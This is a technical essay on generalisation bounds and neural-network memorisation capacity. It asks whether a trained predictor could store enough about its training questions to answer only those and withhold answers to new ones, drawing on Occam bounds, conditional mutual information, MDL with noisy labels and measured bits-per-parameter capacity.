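For neural networks, the bound can be far above the actual failure rate. Writing each weight of Blier and Ollivier's MNIST network in 32 bits takes about 143 bits per training image. At that length, the bound allows the network to fail on all but one in 2^143 new images, yet good networks for this task classify nearly all new images correctly. A shorter code would lower the bound, but even a very long code is not evidence that a network withholds answers.

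By the bound, a short program that fits a large training set must answer most new questions. The bound doesn't determine whether a long program that fits a small training set will do the same, so finding out requires testing the program on new questions or looking at how it works.

### Guessing which questions the procedure used

Code length is a crude measure of what a program retains about its training set, and it may be infinite for a program whose parameters are real numbers. The plain mutual information in Manoj and Srebro's inequality can also be infinite, because a single real-valued data point can hold unlimited information. Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, propose a narrower measure that stays finite.

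As in the measure that Yang and colleagues describe, a random half of 2n questions goes into the training set. Here the questions come from one distribution and form n pairs, and a coin toss decides which question in each pair is used for training. The other is called a "ghost". The conditional mutual information (CMI) of the training procedure is the number of bits that an observer who already has the pairs learns about the n coin tosses from the trained predictor.

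If the procedure always returns the same predictor, the CMI is zero. If it reveals k of its training questions and nothing about the others, the CMI is k bits. The CMI can't exceed n bits, because there are only n coins. A predictor that answers its training questions and withholds answers to all new ones reaches this maximum, because the observer can ask it both questions in each pair and work out every toss from which one it answers.

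For procedures that always fit the training set, Steinke and Zakynthinou prove that

average error on new questions ≤ CMI/n,

with CMI in bits. (They use natural logarithms, which adds a factor of ln 2.) They also show that the constant is the best possible. So a procedure with a CMI of a tenth of a bit per training question produces predictors that withhold on at most 10% of new questions on average.

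Wang and Mao (2023), in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds from Supersamples*, turn the inequality into an equation by looking only at which questions the predictor gets right. If it gets the ghost in a pair wrong, the observer learns how that pair's coin toss landed, because a predictor that fits its training set can fail only on ghosts. If it gets both questions right, the observer learns nothing. The average error on new questions is therefore exactly the average number of bits per pair that these results reveal. In the withholding case, a predictor with w = 0.3 reveals 0.3 bits per pair through its behaviour alone.

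A withholding rate of 99% thus corresponds to 0.99 bits per pair, whereas a filter with that rate needs at least 6.6 bits per question. The filter needs more information because it has to reject 99% of all the questions anyone might ask, while revealing a coin toss only requires the predictor to treat one question differently from a single alternative.

For the same reason, CMI gives a weaker bound than the Occam bound when only a program's length is known. A procedure whose programs have at most L bits has a CMI of at most L bits, which gives an error of at most L/n for n questions. For a million-bit program and 100 million questions, the CMI bound is 1% and the Occam bound is 0.7%. With one million questions, they are 100% and 50%. CMI is more useful when the procedure retains much less about its data than the length of its programs would allow.

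Support vector machines, for example, separate two classes of points with the flat boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. Haghifam, Dziugaite and colleagues (2021) prove in *Towards a Unified Information-Theoretic Framework for Generalization* that when a flat boundary can separate the classes perfectly, the CMI for points with d coordinates is at most 2(d + 1) bits, whatever the precision of the weights. With 1,000 coordinates and a million training points, the average error on new points is therefore at most 0.2%. Applying the Occam bound to the 1,001 parameters, written in 32 bits each, gives a limit of 2.2%, eleven times as high.

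A high CMI doesn't prove that a predictor withholds answers to new questions. Steinke and Zakynthinou point out that when several predictors fit equally well, a pathological procedure could use the choice between them to encode extra information about its data. Suppose the task is to say whether a number exceeds a hidden threshold. Any cut-off between the largest training number labelled "no" and the smallest labelled "yes" fits the data, so a procedure could write the whole training list into the later decimal places of its cut-off. An observer who knew the scheme could read off every coin toss, so the CMI would be n bits. But the predictor only compares numbers with the cut-off, so it would still answer nearly every new question correctly.

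Steinke and Zakynthinou also define evaluated CMI, which measures only what the observer can learn from the predictor's successes and failures on the 2n questions. In the threshold example with a million training numbers, the cut-off itself may reveal a million bits, but by a theorem of Haghifam and colleagues, the successes and failures reveal at most about 23. They also prove that, for any procedure that always fits its training set, the error on new questions tends to zero as n grows if and only if evaluated CMI grows more slowly than n. A list that the predictor never consults can raise CMI to its maximum, but evaluated CMI rises only when the predictor's successes and failures depend on which questions were in the training set.

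CMI is weak at ruling out rare failures because it averages over training runs. Steinke and Zakynthinou describe a procedure that usually returns a fixed predictor but, with probability p, returns one that has completely overfitted its data. Its CMI is only about pn bits. A CMI of n/1,000 bits therefore allows one run in a thousand to produce a predictor that withholds answers to every new question. The Occam bound is much better at excluding such runs, because each halving of δ requires only one more bit.

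Engineers can also limit CMI without making the predictor smaller. One way is to use a differentially private training procedure, which adds enough noise that no single training item can change the probability of any of the procedure's outputs by more than a set factor. A parameter, here called a, sets this factor, and Steinke and Zakynthinou's results imply a CMI of at most 0.72 × a² × n bits. With a = 0.1, a procedure that fits its training set can withhold on at most 0.7% of new questions on average, even if the network has a trillion weights. This limit grows with the square of a, and at a = 1.2 it exceeds 100% and so guarantees nothing.

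A procedure this noisy will rarely fit every training question, so another of their theorems is more relevant. It shows that the average failure rate on new questions is at most twice the rate on training questions plus 2.08 × CMI/n, with CMI in bits. A procedure with a = 0.1 that fails on 2% of its training questions would fail on at most 5.5% of new ones on average.

CMI can also be almost zero without any added noise, if there are enough training questions to single out one rule. Steinke and Zakynthinou show this for parity functions, which report whether the number of 1s in some hidden subset of d input bits is odd or even. If the number of random training questions, n, is comfortably larger than d, almost certainly only one parity function fits all the answers. A learner that chooses among parity functions will then return the same program whichever questions it saw. Its CMI is at most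 a constant times n × 2^(d − n). For 20 input bits and 50 questions, n × 2^(d − n) is below one ten-millionth. An observer with the finished program could guess which questions the learner had used hardly better than chance.

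## What the shortest program does at different dataset sizes

A parity function on 20 input bits takes 20 bits to specify, one for each input bit to indicate whether it belongs to the hidden subset. Storing the one-bit answers to the training questions takes 10 bits for ten questions and 50 bits for 50. A preference for short programs therefore favours stored answers when the training set is small and the rule when it is large.

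The same comparison works for larger predictors, but a list of answers is only useful if the program can find the right one for each question. A table like the one that separates girls' names from boys' names can do this without storing the questions.

### Storing answers without the questions

*ε-Cost Sharding* (2025), a paper on building such tables for trillions of entries, gives n × r bits as the general minimum for storing n answers of r bits each. The minimum for recognising a set doesn't apply, because these tables may return any answer to a question outside the set.

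Suppose three true-or-false questions, A, B and C, have the answers "true", "false" and "true". The table has three cells of one bit each, and a hash function assigns some cells to every possible question. It assigns cells 1 and 2 to A, cells 2 and 3 to B, and cell 2 to C. To answer a question, the program adds up the bits in its cells and returns "true" if the sum is odd. The sums for A and C must therefore be odd and the sum for B even, so the cells must contain 0, 1 and 1.

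Suppose someone asks a new question, D, and the hash function assigns it cells 1 and 3. The sum is 1, so the program returns "true", whatever the right answer is. The hash function assigns cells to every question, so the program always returns an answer. Nothing in the three bits shows that A was in the training set and D was not.

The equations for the cells can contradict each other. *Learned Static Function Data Structures* (Hermann, Lehmann and colleagues, 2025) puts the chance of a solution at about 29% when there are as many cells as questions and the hash function is fully random. A builder could try several hash functions, but each lookup would then have to add up bits from all over the table. The paper's design assigns each question cells within a short window, for example 64 neighbouring cells, and moves questions that don't fit to a second table. On large inputs, it takes at most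 about 1.2% more space than the minimum.

### Four predictors

Let C be the number of bits in a rule that computes the right answer to any question. Engineers could build four predictors that answer all n training questions correctly.

| Predictor | Code length | Response to new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | C | Right answer |
| Table | n × r | Arbitrary answer |
| Table with filter | n × (r + log₂(1/ε)) | Refusal, or an arbitrary answer to a share ε |
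| Rule with filter | C + n × log₂(1/ε) | Refusal, or the right answer to a share ε |

Suppose the rule takes 10 million bits, each question has four options (so r = 2), and the filter has a 1% false-positive rate, so it takes 6.64 bits per question. The lengths in millions of bits, excluding the short hash routines, are as follows.

| Training questions | Rule | Table | Table with filter | Rule with filter |
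|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 10.7 |
| 1 million | 10 | 2 | 8.6 | 16.6 |
| 5 million | 10 | 10 | 43.2 | 43.2 |
| 100 million | 10 | 200 | 864 | 674 |

At one million questions, the plain table is the shortest of the four programs, and the table with a filter is also shorter than the rule. The rule becomes shorter than the filtered table at about 1.16 million questions and shorter than the plain table at 5 million. Above 5 million, the rule is the shortest program, and it answers new questions correctly. Whether the shortest of these programs generalises therefore depends on the size of the dataset.

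Adding a filter to the plain rule takes extra bits and corrects no training answers, so the filtered rule is longer than the plain rule at every dataset size, whatever the values of C, r and ε (as long as ε is below 100%). Only the filtered rule withholds answers it could have computed, so the shortest of the four programs never does.

Below 1.16 million questions, though, a program that refuses 99% of new questions is still shorter than the rule. So a program shorter than the best general rule may still contain a list of its training questions, because leaving out the rule can make room for the list.

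Both tables also fail on as many new questions as the Occam bound allows for programs of their length. With two bits per training question, a program can fail on at most 75% of new ones, and a table that in effect guesses among four equally likely options fails on exactly 75%. With 8.64 bits, the limit is 99.75%, which the filtered table reaches because it responds to only 1% of new questions and gets a quarter of those right.

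The crossover points depend on how much space the answers need. With 20-bit answers, the rule becomes shorter than the plain table above 500,000 questions. Above about 750,000, the filtered rule is also shorter than the plain table, though still longer than the rule alone. If some answers are much more common than others, the table can use shorter codes for them. Hermann and colleagues give the example of web addresses labelled good (95%), AI-generated junk (4%) or phishing (1%). These labels take as little as 0.32 bits each on average, so a table would remain shorter than a 10-million-bit rule up to about 31 million addresses.

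### Rules that are partly right

Many programs fall between a complete rule and a plain table. Hermann and colleagues combine a small model, which gives a probability for each possible answer, with a table that stores whatever the model leaves uncertain. If the model gives the right answer probability p, the table ideally needs log₂(1/p) bits to store that answer. A confident, correct prediction therefore adds almost nothing to the table, while a confident mistake adds many bits.

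One of their datasets has 235,795 web addresses, each labelled legitimate or phishing. A plain table of the labels takes about one bit per address. A logistic regression with 16 parameters classified 99.4% of held-out addresses correctly and reduced the table to 0.045 bits per address, while its parameters added 0.001. A neural network with 851 parameters classified 99.7% correctly and reduced the table to 0.024 bits, but its parameters added 0.058. The logistic regression therefore gave the shorter program.

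By these figures, the network would overtake the logistic regression at about 650,000 addresses if each model's accuracy stayed the same. As in the comparison of the four predictors, the better rule makes up for its extra length only when the dataset is large enough.

Including a weak rule can also shorten the program. On 1.16 million songs in 82 genres, their best network named the right genre for only 29% of held-out songs, yet it reduced the total from 6.25 to 3.96 bits per song. Stored corrections took up 3.84 of those bits, or 97% of the shortest program they found for this task. As a dataset grows, the shortest program can move gradually from stored answers towards a rule, and it may do somewhat better than guessing on new questions well before it contains a complete rule.

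Hermann and colleagues note that overfitting is desirable here, since the program only has to be right on the stored items. But when they deliberately let the models overfit, the results barely changed. They suggest that the models were too small to memorise the training data.

### Noisy labels

Suppose a random 10% of the training answers in a true-or-false exam are wrong, and a program must reproduce every answer, including the wrong ones. Even a program with a perfect rule would then need corrections. Manoj and Srebro study how the shortest program that reproduces all the training answers performs on new questions.

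One program that fits the training set contains the correct rule and a list of the mislabelled questions, on which it flips the rule's answer. It would flip almost no new answers, but a far shorter program also fits the training set. If each question is 1,000 bits long, listing the mislabelled ones takes about 100 bits per training question, averaged over the whole training set.

It uses a numbered list of random functions, like Manoj and Srebro's perverse training procedure, but here each function returns "flip" on 10% of all questions. The chance that a given function flips exactly the mislabelled questions in a training set of m is

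0.1^(0.1m) × 0.9^(0.9m) = 2^(−0.469m).

A list somewhat longer than 2^(0.469m) will therefore almost certainly include a function that works, and the program only has to store its number. This takes 0.47 bits per training question. In general, for a noise rate L\*, the number of bits is the binary entropy

H(L\*) = L\* × log₂(1/L\*) + (1 − L\*) × log₂(1/(1 − L\*)).

Manoj and Srebro prove that a short routine can generate a suitable list. For a million questions of 1,000 bits each, the corrections take 469,000 bits, plus about 70 bits and the length of the routine.

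The chosen function contains no list of the mislabelled questions, so it also returns "flip" on 10% of new questions. These unwanted corrections are the spill. If the answers to new questions are as noisy as the training answers, the program disagrees with 2L\*(1 − L\*), or 18%, of them, because it sometimes flips when the given answer is right and sometimes doesn't flip when the given answer is wrong. The rule alone would disagree with only 10%. Compared with the true answers, the rule makes no mistakes and the program is wrong on 10% of new questions.

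Manoj and Srebro prove that the error of the shortest program approaches 2L\*(1 − L\*) as the training set grows. The corrections already take H(L\*) bits per question, so a program not much longer than that has no room for information about which questions were in the training set. If s is the average share of new questions on which a program departs from the correct rule, then any program that fits all m training answers satisfies

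KL(L\*‖s) ≤ (average length − m × H(L\*))/m.

If the rule takes 10 million bits and there are a billion training questions, the right-hand side is about 0.01 bits for the shortest program, so the spill must be between about 7% and 14%.

Noise forces a program to store nearly half a bit about every training question, but the most compact way of storing this information does not help the program recognise those questions. The program departs from the rule on a tenth of both training and new questions. It has no test for whether a question was in its training set, so it would need more bits to withhold answers to new ones.

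### The price of less spill

The inequality also gives the number of bits needed to reduce the spill. Rearranged, it requires at least

H(L\*) + KL(L\*‖s) = L\* × log₂(1/s) + (1 − L\*) × log₂(1/(1 − s))

bits per training question. A program can approach this minimum by searching through random functions that return "flip" on a share s of all questions instead of a share L\*. Such functions are less likely to fit the training set, so the list has to be longer. For 10% noise and 1% spill, the formula gives 0.1 × 6.64 + 0.9 × 0.0145, or about 0.68 bits. The error on noisy new answers is s + L\* − 2sL\*, or 10.8%.

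| Spill | Bits per training question | Error on noisy new answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 50% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 18% |
| 1% | 0.68 | 10.8% |
| 0.1% | 1.00 | 10.1% |

At 50% spill, the rule makes no difference to new answers, so a plain table of the training answers would do equally well. Reducing the spill from 10% to 1% takes 0.21 extra bits per question, and another tenfold reduction takes about 0.32. Those bits act as a filter that holds only the mislabelled questions. A filter with a 1% false-positive rate for a tenth of the training set takes 0.66 bits per training question, close to the 0.68 in the table. Unlike a withholding predictor's filter, this one makes the program more accurate on new questions. The shortest program still omits it, because the training answers are equally correct without it.

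Noise also increases the number of questions needed before a rule is shorter than a plain table. If 10% of the training answers in the four-option exam are wrong, and each wrong option is equally likely, the corrections take 0.47 bits per question to specify which answers are wrong and another 0.16 bits to specify which option replaces the right one. A 10-million-bit rule with these corrections becomes shorter than the plain table at about 7.3 million questions, compared with 5 million without noise.

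These figures assume that noise is equally likely on every question. Manoj and Srebro also consider noise confined to a recognisable kind of question. If a fifth of all questions have answers decided by a coin toss and the rest have no noise, the overall noise rate is still 10%. The shortest program can limit its corrections to that fifth, where no predictor does better than chance, so its error approaches 10% instead of 18%. For noise that can depend on the question in any way, they prove only an upper limit on its error of 1 − 2^(−H(L\*)), or about 28%. They do not know whether the shortest program ever does worse than 2L\*(1 − L\*).

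Searching the list for a suitable function is infeasible, but Hermann and colleagues' design gives a practical alternative. For 10% noise, it would use a filter with three-bit fingerprints to hold the mislabelled questions, and a table with one bit for each training question that passes the filter, to exclude false positives. Per training question, the filter takes 0.3 bits and the table 0.21, for a total of 0.51. A new question passes the filter one time in eight, and the table then returns an arbitrary bit, so the program would wrongly flip about 6% of new answers. Its error on noisy new answers would be about 15%.

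### Leaving mistakes uncorrected

A program that has to reproduce every training answer must include the corrections. MDL in its two-part form has no such requirement, because the sender can transmit the mistakes separately from the predictor. Zhu and Srebro (2025), in *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*, analyse a version with an adjustable weight λ on the predictor's length. It chooses the predictor H that minimises

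λ × L(H) + log₂ C(m, k),

where k is the number of training answers H gets wrong and C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of m. Setting λ = 1 gives the ordinary two-part code.

With 10% noise, the second term is about 0.469m bits for a correct rule without corrections. Including the corrections reduces that term to zero but makes the predictor 0.469m bits longer, which adds λ × 0.469m to the total. The two totals are therefore almost equal at λ = 1. At λ = 2, the corrections add twice as much as they save, so the total is lower without them. Including them gives the lower total at λ = 1/2.

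Zhu and Srebro calculate the largest error that this method can approach as the training set grows, over all languages and all distributions of questions and answers. If the language contains a predictor that is wrong 10% of the time, their formula gives the following limits.

| Weight λ | Largest limiting error |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48% |
| 1 | 28% |
| 2 | 17% |
| 10 | 11% |

As λ approaches zero, the method has to fit every training answer, and the limit rises to 100%. If λ instead grows with the training set, but more slowly than m/log m, the error falls to 10%, the same as the good predictor's. One suitable choice is roughly √(m/L), where L is the length of the good predictor in bits. For a 10-million-bit rule and a billion questions, this is about 10. If λ exceeds about 10m, the method can pick a very short predictor that barely beats chance.

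The worst cases come from languages that cannot express "this rule, with these corrections". In one construction, a good predictor is wrong 10% of the time, and infinitely many bad ones are each wrong 25% of the time. A bad predictor fits all m training answers by luck with probability 0.75^m, so specifying one that does takes about 0.415m bits. Listing the good predictor's mistakes takes more, 0.469m bits, so the ordinary two-part code chooses a bad predictor.

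A general-purpose programming language avoids the worst of this because a program can always combine the good rule with corrections, which take 0.469 bits per question. Manoj and Srebro can therefore limit the error to 28% even for programs that fit all the training data, whereas the limit for arbitrary languages is 100%. When the noise is independent of the questions, the ordinary two-part code eventually settles on the best predictor as the training set grows, but no single training-set size is enough for all languages and distributions.

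### Uncomputable lengths and ordinary training

No general method can find the shortest program or its length. This is a weaker objection to all these comparisons when the dataset is large, because any working program sets an upper limit on that length. If engineers have a 10-million-bit rule that answers 100 million training questions, the shortest program has at most 10 million bits. By the Occam bound, it then fails on at most about 6.7% of new questions, even if nobody ever finds it. If the same rule answers a billion training questions, the limit is 0.7%.

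Uncomputability is a more serious problem for small datasets. The table is the shortest program for a million questions only if no rule takes fewer than two million bits, and engineers who know a 10-million-bit rule generally cannot rule out a much shorter one. The crossover at 5 million questions is therefore an upper limit, and the shortest program may start to generalise with far fewer questions.

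The available upper limits can also be loose. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in ten classes, and listing their labels takes 166,000 bits. Blier and Ollivier encoded the labels in 45,300 bits with a sequential code. Their variational code, which stores weights only as precisely as the predictions require, took 89,000 bits, about twice as many.

A second objection is that ordinary training reduces prediction errors rather than minimising code length. The difference can be large. When Blier and Ollivier gave MNIST images random labels, ordinary training could fit the labels. When they instead trained the same kind of network to minimise the variational code length, it gave every label equal probability, and its weights held no information about the labels.

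Minimisation may not be necessary, however. Suppose a network's weights are chosen at random from all settings that fit the training answers. Let 2^(−C) be the share of all possible settings that implement the correct rule, so that C replaces the rule's code length in the argument. A setting that withholds on half of all questions has only a 2^(−n) chance of answering all n random training questions. Among the settings that fit, those that withhold this much are therefore, on average, at most 2^(C − n) times as common as those that implement the correct rule. If C is 10 million and n is 100 million, a random choice will practically never withhold that much.

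*Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (Harel, Hoza and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for noisy labels, using networks whose weights are all 0 or 1. For independent noise, the smallest network that fits every training answer approaches the same error of 2L\*(1 − L\*) that Manoj and Srebro found for programs. A network chosen at random from all those of a given size that fit also approaches this error, even if it has far more weights than training items. The extra weights do little harm because many settings switch off the surplus neurons. Once a neuron is off, its incoming weights can take any value, so many settings of a large network give the same small solution.

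This result requires at least 16 layers, and their width in neurons must grow faster than the number of training items to the power 3/4, which is already more than 30,000 for a million items. Harel and colleagues acknowledge that such sizes may be impractical for real datasets. Gradient descent, the usual training method, also does not sample at random from the settings that fit, so the theorem does not establish which of them it will find.

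## How much of its training data a neural network can store and needs to store

A neural network's weight file, capacity and shortest description can have very different sizes in bits. The weight file contains every parameter, so eight billion parameters at 16 bits each take up 128 billion bits, or 16 gigabytes. The capacity is the largest number of bits the network can store about its training data. The shortest description is the shortest program that gives the same answers as the network. For a network that has learned a parity function on 20 input bits, that program takes little more than 20 bits, even if the weight file takes up gigabytes.

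The Occam bound is lowest when it uses the shortest description, but no general method can find that description. Researchers have had more success measuring capacity, which limits how much information a network can hold about its training set. By Manoj and Srebro's version of the bound, capacity therefore also limits how often the network can withhold answers. A network that can hold only a million bits about its training questions can't withhold answers more often than a million-bit filter can, however large its weight file is.

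### Fitting random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) assigned random labels to the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and trained standard networks on them. A network with 1.65 million parameters fitted every label. It classified 9.8% of test images correctly, about the rate expected by chance with ten classes. When they trained the same network on the true labels, it again fitted all of them but classified 86% of test images correctly. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95% of about a million random labels from 1,000 classes.

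*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why this result was a puzzle. Classical theory predicts that a network whose architecture can express only simple functions will have similar error rates on training and new images. With random labels, the error on new images has to be high, so such a network would also have a high training error. The actual training error was close to zero, so the architecture alone does not force a network to find a rule.

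The result is weaker evidence about recognition. The 50,000 labels contain 166,000 bits, or about 0.1 bits per parameter, which is far less than the network could store. The task also required the network to store only labels, which a table can do without recognising the images.

### Filling a network with random strings

To measure capacity, researchers have to separate what a model remembers about particular texts from what it knows in general. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, do this with a reference model that stands for general knowledge. The unintended memorisation of a text x is

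H(x | reference) − H(x | reference and trained model),

where H is the length of the shortest description of x, given whatever follows the bar. They estimate these lengths from the probabilities that the models give to x. If the reference model needs 200 bits to encode a passage and the trained model needs 150, the trained model has memorised 50 bits.

One of the paper's examples is the question "What is 2^100?", whose answer has 31 digits. A reference model that can do arithmetic predicts these digits without having seen them, so a trained model that gets them right has memorised almost nothing. A random string of 31 digits contains 103 bits, and a model that reproduces it with certainty has memorised all 103 bits.

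For natural text, the result depends on the choice of reference model. Morris and colleagues avoid this problem by training on random strings, which have no general pattern to learn. Each string had 64 tokens (the units of text a language model reads and writes), drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained exactly 704 bits. They trained small transformers for a million steps on sets of different sizes. As the sets grew, the total number of memorised bits rose and then levelled off.

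A model with 6.86 million parameters stored at most 25.1 million bits, the content of about 35,700 strings of 704 bits each. If it is trained on ten times as many strings, it can store on average only about 70 bits of each. Across all the models, capacity was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers doubles the size of the weight file but raised average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

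These are lower bounds on what the weights could hold, because gradient descent may not find the best way to use them. Morris and colleagues also measured capacity only on small models, with up to about 20 million parameters. The full study included models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters, but they used the largest to test a formula for membership inference.

### Other estimates of capacity

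Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies and estimated how many bits of factual information the models stored. With 1,000 exposures to each fact, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter, and with 100 exposures about 1 bit. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits each did not reduce the amount stored, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

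Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, argue that earlier studies tuned and trained their models too little. They looked for the smallest one-layer transformer that could learn a whole set of random facts of the form "Paris, capital of, France", showing the models each fact up to 40,000 times. The width needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, which might suggest that storing facts takes a far smaller model than other studies found.

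However, this result leaves out the embedding table, which has a row of parameters for every person, place or thing in the facts. The largest set had 49,920 facts, whose answers contain about 700,000 bits. The transformer layer had 4,617 parameters, far too few to hold that many bits, while the embedding table had about 316,000. Counting all parameters, Basareh and colleagues also get about 2 bits per parameter.

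Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, applied the random-string method to pretrained models. They compared full fine-tuning, which changes every weight, with LoRA adapters, the small add-on matrices that Guo and Li also used. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained two-layer transformers on short equations with random answers.

| Study | What the networks stored | Bits per parameter |
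|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings | 3.5–3.8 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts in invented biographies | 2 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts | 2.0–2.2 |
| Tan and colleagues, full fine-tuning | Random strings | 3.95 |
| Tan and colleagues, LoRA adapters | Random strings | 2.0–3.4 |
| Song and Ye | Random answers | 0.8 |

The studies differ in what the network has to store, how long it trains, and whether it has to get everything right. All the estimates are below 4 bits per parameter, even though each parameter takes up 16 or 32 bits during training.

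### Room for a list

At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, a model with eight billion parameters would hold about 29 billion bits. This is an extrapolation, because the networks they measured were at least 400 times smaller. They mention an eight-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens. If each passage has 2,000 tokens, that is 7.5 billion passages, with 3.8 bits for each. A membership filter with 3.8 bits per item has a false-positive rate of 7%, so the model could in principle tell its training passages from 93% of new ones.

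But this would use up the whole network. If only a tenth of the model's capacity were available for the list, it would have 0.38 bits per passage and could exclude only 23% of new passages. If the true capacity is 2 bits per parameter, a list that used the whole network would still mistakenly accept 23% of new passages. Shorter passages are harder to recognise because there are more of them. There would be 234 billion passages of 64 tokens, and the full 29 billion bits would exclude only 8% of new ones.

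It is uncertain how much capacity a model would use to store individual passages. Guo and Li argue that random facts compete for memory with grammar, reasoning and other structured knowledge, which takes priority because it reduces the training loss more. Allen-Zhu and Li found a similar effect when they mixed useful biographies with seven times as much junk text. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the model stored a twentieth as many useful bits as it did without the junk. When they put a special token in front of the useful text, it stored half as many.

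Fine-tuning sets are much smaller. Recognising a million questions with a 1% false-positive rate takes 6.6 million bits, or about 0.02% of the same model's capacity. Reducing the false-positive rate to one in a million would raise that share to 0.07%. At a 1% rate, about four billion questions would fill the model's capacity.

Even an adapter would have enough room for the list. Tan and colleagues estimate that a typical adapter for a seven-billion-parameter model has 40 million parameters and can hold about 80 million bits, twelve times as many as the list needs. Guo and Li's adapters stored far fewer bits per parameter. At that rate, 40 million parameters would hold 7 to 11 million bits, which is still enough.

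Tan and colleagues' results suggest that pretraining does not leave a network too full to store a new list, at least for small models. A pretrained model with 2.2 million parameters stored slightly more bits per parameter during full fine-tuning than Morris and colleagues found in models trained from scratch, although the new strings may have overwritten earlier knowledge. Capacity therefore limits how well a model can recognise its pretraining data, but is very unlikely to stop the model recognising its fine-tuning questions.

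The training objective may have the opposite effect. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict whole texts, so it benefits from knowing which questions occur in them. Allen-Zhu and Li include this kind of information when they count the bits in a set of biographies. They draw the names from 160 million possibilities, so specifying which million people are in a set takes about 8.8 bits per person, plus about 48 bits for each person's facts. In fine-tuning, engineers often train the model only on the answers, as Tan and colleagues did. The model then has plenty of room for a list of questions, but storing one does not directly reduce its loss.

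### When networks use the room

Morris and colleagues also trained models on web text, after removing duplicate passages. When the training set was small, the models memorised much of it. Their performance on new text worsened as the training set grew towards their capacity, then improved once the set exceeded that capacity. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model without room to store each passage separately has to share information between passages, and so learns general patterns. This change resembles the point at which a rule becomes shorter than a table of answers.

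They then gave each model the first 32 tokens of a passage and checked whether the model could complete it. With very small training sets, the models completed every training passage. With the largest sets, they completed training passages hardly more often than new ones, so nearly all their successes came from general knowledge of the language.

However, a network can generalise even when it has room to memorise all its training answers. Song and Ye trained transformers to divide modulo a prime, using half of all possible questions. For the prime 113, this gives 6,328 training questions, whose answers would take about 43,000 bits to store without a rule. By their capacity estimate, a network with about 55,000 parameters could hold them. Somewhat larger networks still learned to divide without memorising the answers first.

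Song and Ye explain this by comparing the time needed to memorise the answers with the time needed to learn the rule. In their experiments, random answers that filled a tenth of a network's capacity took about 37 passes through the data to memorise, while answers that filled half of it took about 3,100. A network with little spare capacity therefore memorises slowly and may learn the rule first. Larger networks memorise faster, so they often fit the training answers long before they can answer new questions, a delay known as grokking. The two times were equal at a network size that correlated with, but did not exactly match, the size at which consistent grokking began.

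These experiments are about arithmetic in tiny networks, but Tan and colleagues took a measurement from a real language model. They fine-tuned an adapter with 2.2 million parameters on 2,000 three-digit additions until the model got about 95% of new additions right. They then compared how well it compressed the training answers and a similar set of new answers. Subtracting the same difference in control adapters trained on other additions left about 193 bits specific to the training set, or 0.1 bits per question.

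If this were all the information the adapter had about its training questions, it could withhold answers to at most about 6.5% of new ones. The adapter may have retained more, because the measure misses information that affects something inside the network without affecting the probability of the right answer.

The same kind of adapter stored far more when there was no rule to learn. Tan and colleagues planted random codes in the training data for another task, where the model could answer the other questions from the prompt. After twelve exposures to a two-digit code, the adapter stored 5.4 of its 6.6 bits on average. It stored 4.5 of the 26.4 bits of an eight-digit code after three exposures.

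They also trained adapters with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model produces its own answers and gets a reward for correct ones. These adapters stored about 57 bits specific to the 2,000 additions, and none of the planted codes. The model almost never guessed a code, so it almost never got a reward for one. How much a network stores about individual items therefore depends on its capacity, the training method, and whether the answers follow a rule.

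### How far trained networks compress

The Occam bound depends on how briefly the trained network can be described, not on how much the network could store. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) explains that the simplest such bounds for language models must treat each whole document as one sample, because the words within a document are not independent draws, and that modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. With 200 parameters per document and 3 bits per parameter, the bound would not rule out a model that fails on practically every new document.

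In 2024, Lotfi and colleagues obtained a document-level generalization bound that was better than guessing. According to Finzi and colleagues, the bound required compressing the model more than a hundredfold, which severely reduced its performance. The bound applies only to the compressed model, and the original may behave quite differently on new documents.

Finzi and colleagues use individual tokens as the unit instead. The main quantity in their bound is

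C ≈ (N/D) × b × ln 2,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and b the number of bits per parameter after compression. A common rule for making the best use of computing power gives about 20 tokens per parameter. With 3 bits per parameter, C is then about 0.1.

In their worked example, the loss on new tokens is at most about 1.8 nats per token higher than the training loss (a nat is 1.44 bits). The training loss is around 2 nats, so the loss on new tokens is at most about 3.8 nats, well below the 11 or so that random guessing would give. They also find that larger models trained by this rule compress to fewer bits per parameter, which makes the bound tighter.

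But this bound covers only new tokens that follow contexts from the training data, as if the author of a training document had chosen a different next word. It does not cover new documents. A model that predicted well after every training context and output nonsense after every other context would still satisfy the bound, so the bound is no evidence against withholding answers to new questions.

The same compression would not give a useful bound for passages either. At 20 tokens per parameter and 3 bits per parameter, a model has 300 bits for each 2,000-token passage, about 45 times as many as a filter with a 1% false-positive rate needs. The eight-billion-parameter model has far more training data for its size. If engineers could compress it to 3 bits per parameter, it would have 3.2 bits per passage. If the passages were independent and the compressed model still handled every one correctly,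 it could fail on at most 89% of new passages.

Sequential codes give much shorter lengths, but measures based on them can miss memorised answers. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) takes the sequential code length of the training answers and subtracts the number of bits the final model would need for the same number of new answers. The difference measures how much the model has learned that helps with new questions. For random labels it is close to zero, because they contain nothing that helps predict new ones.

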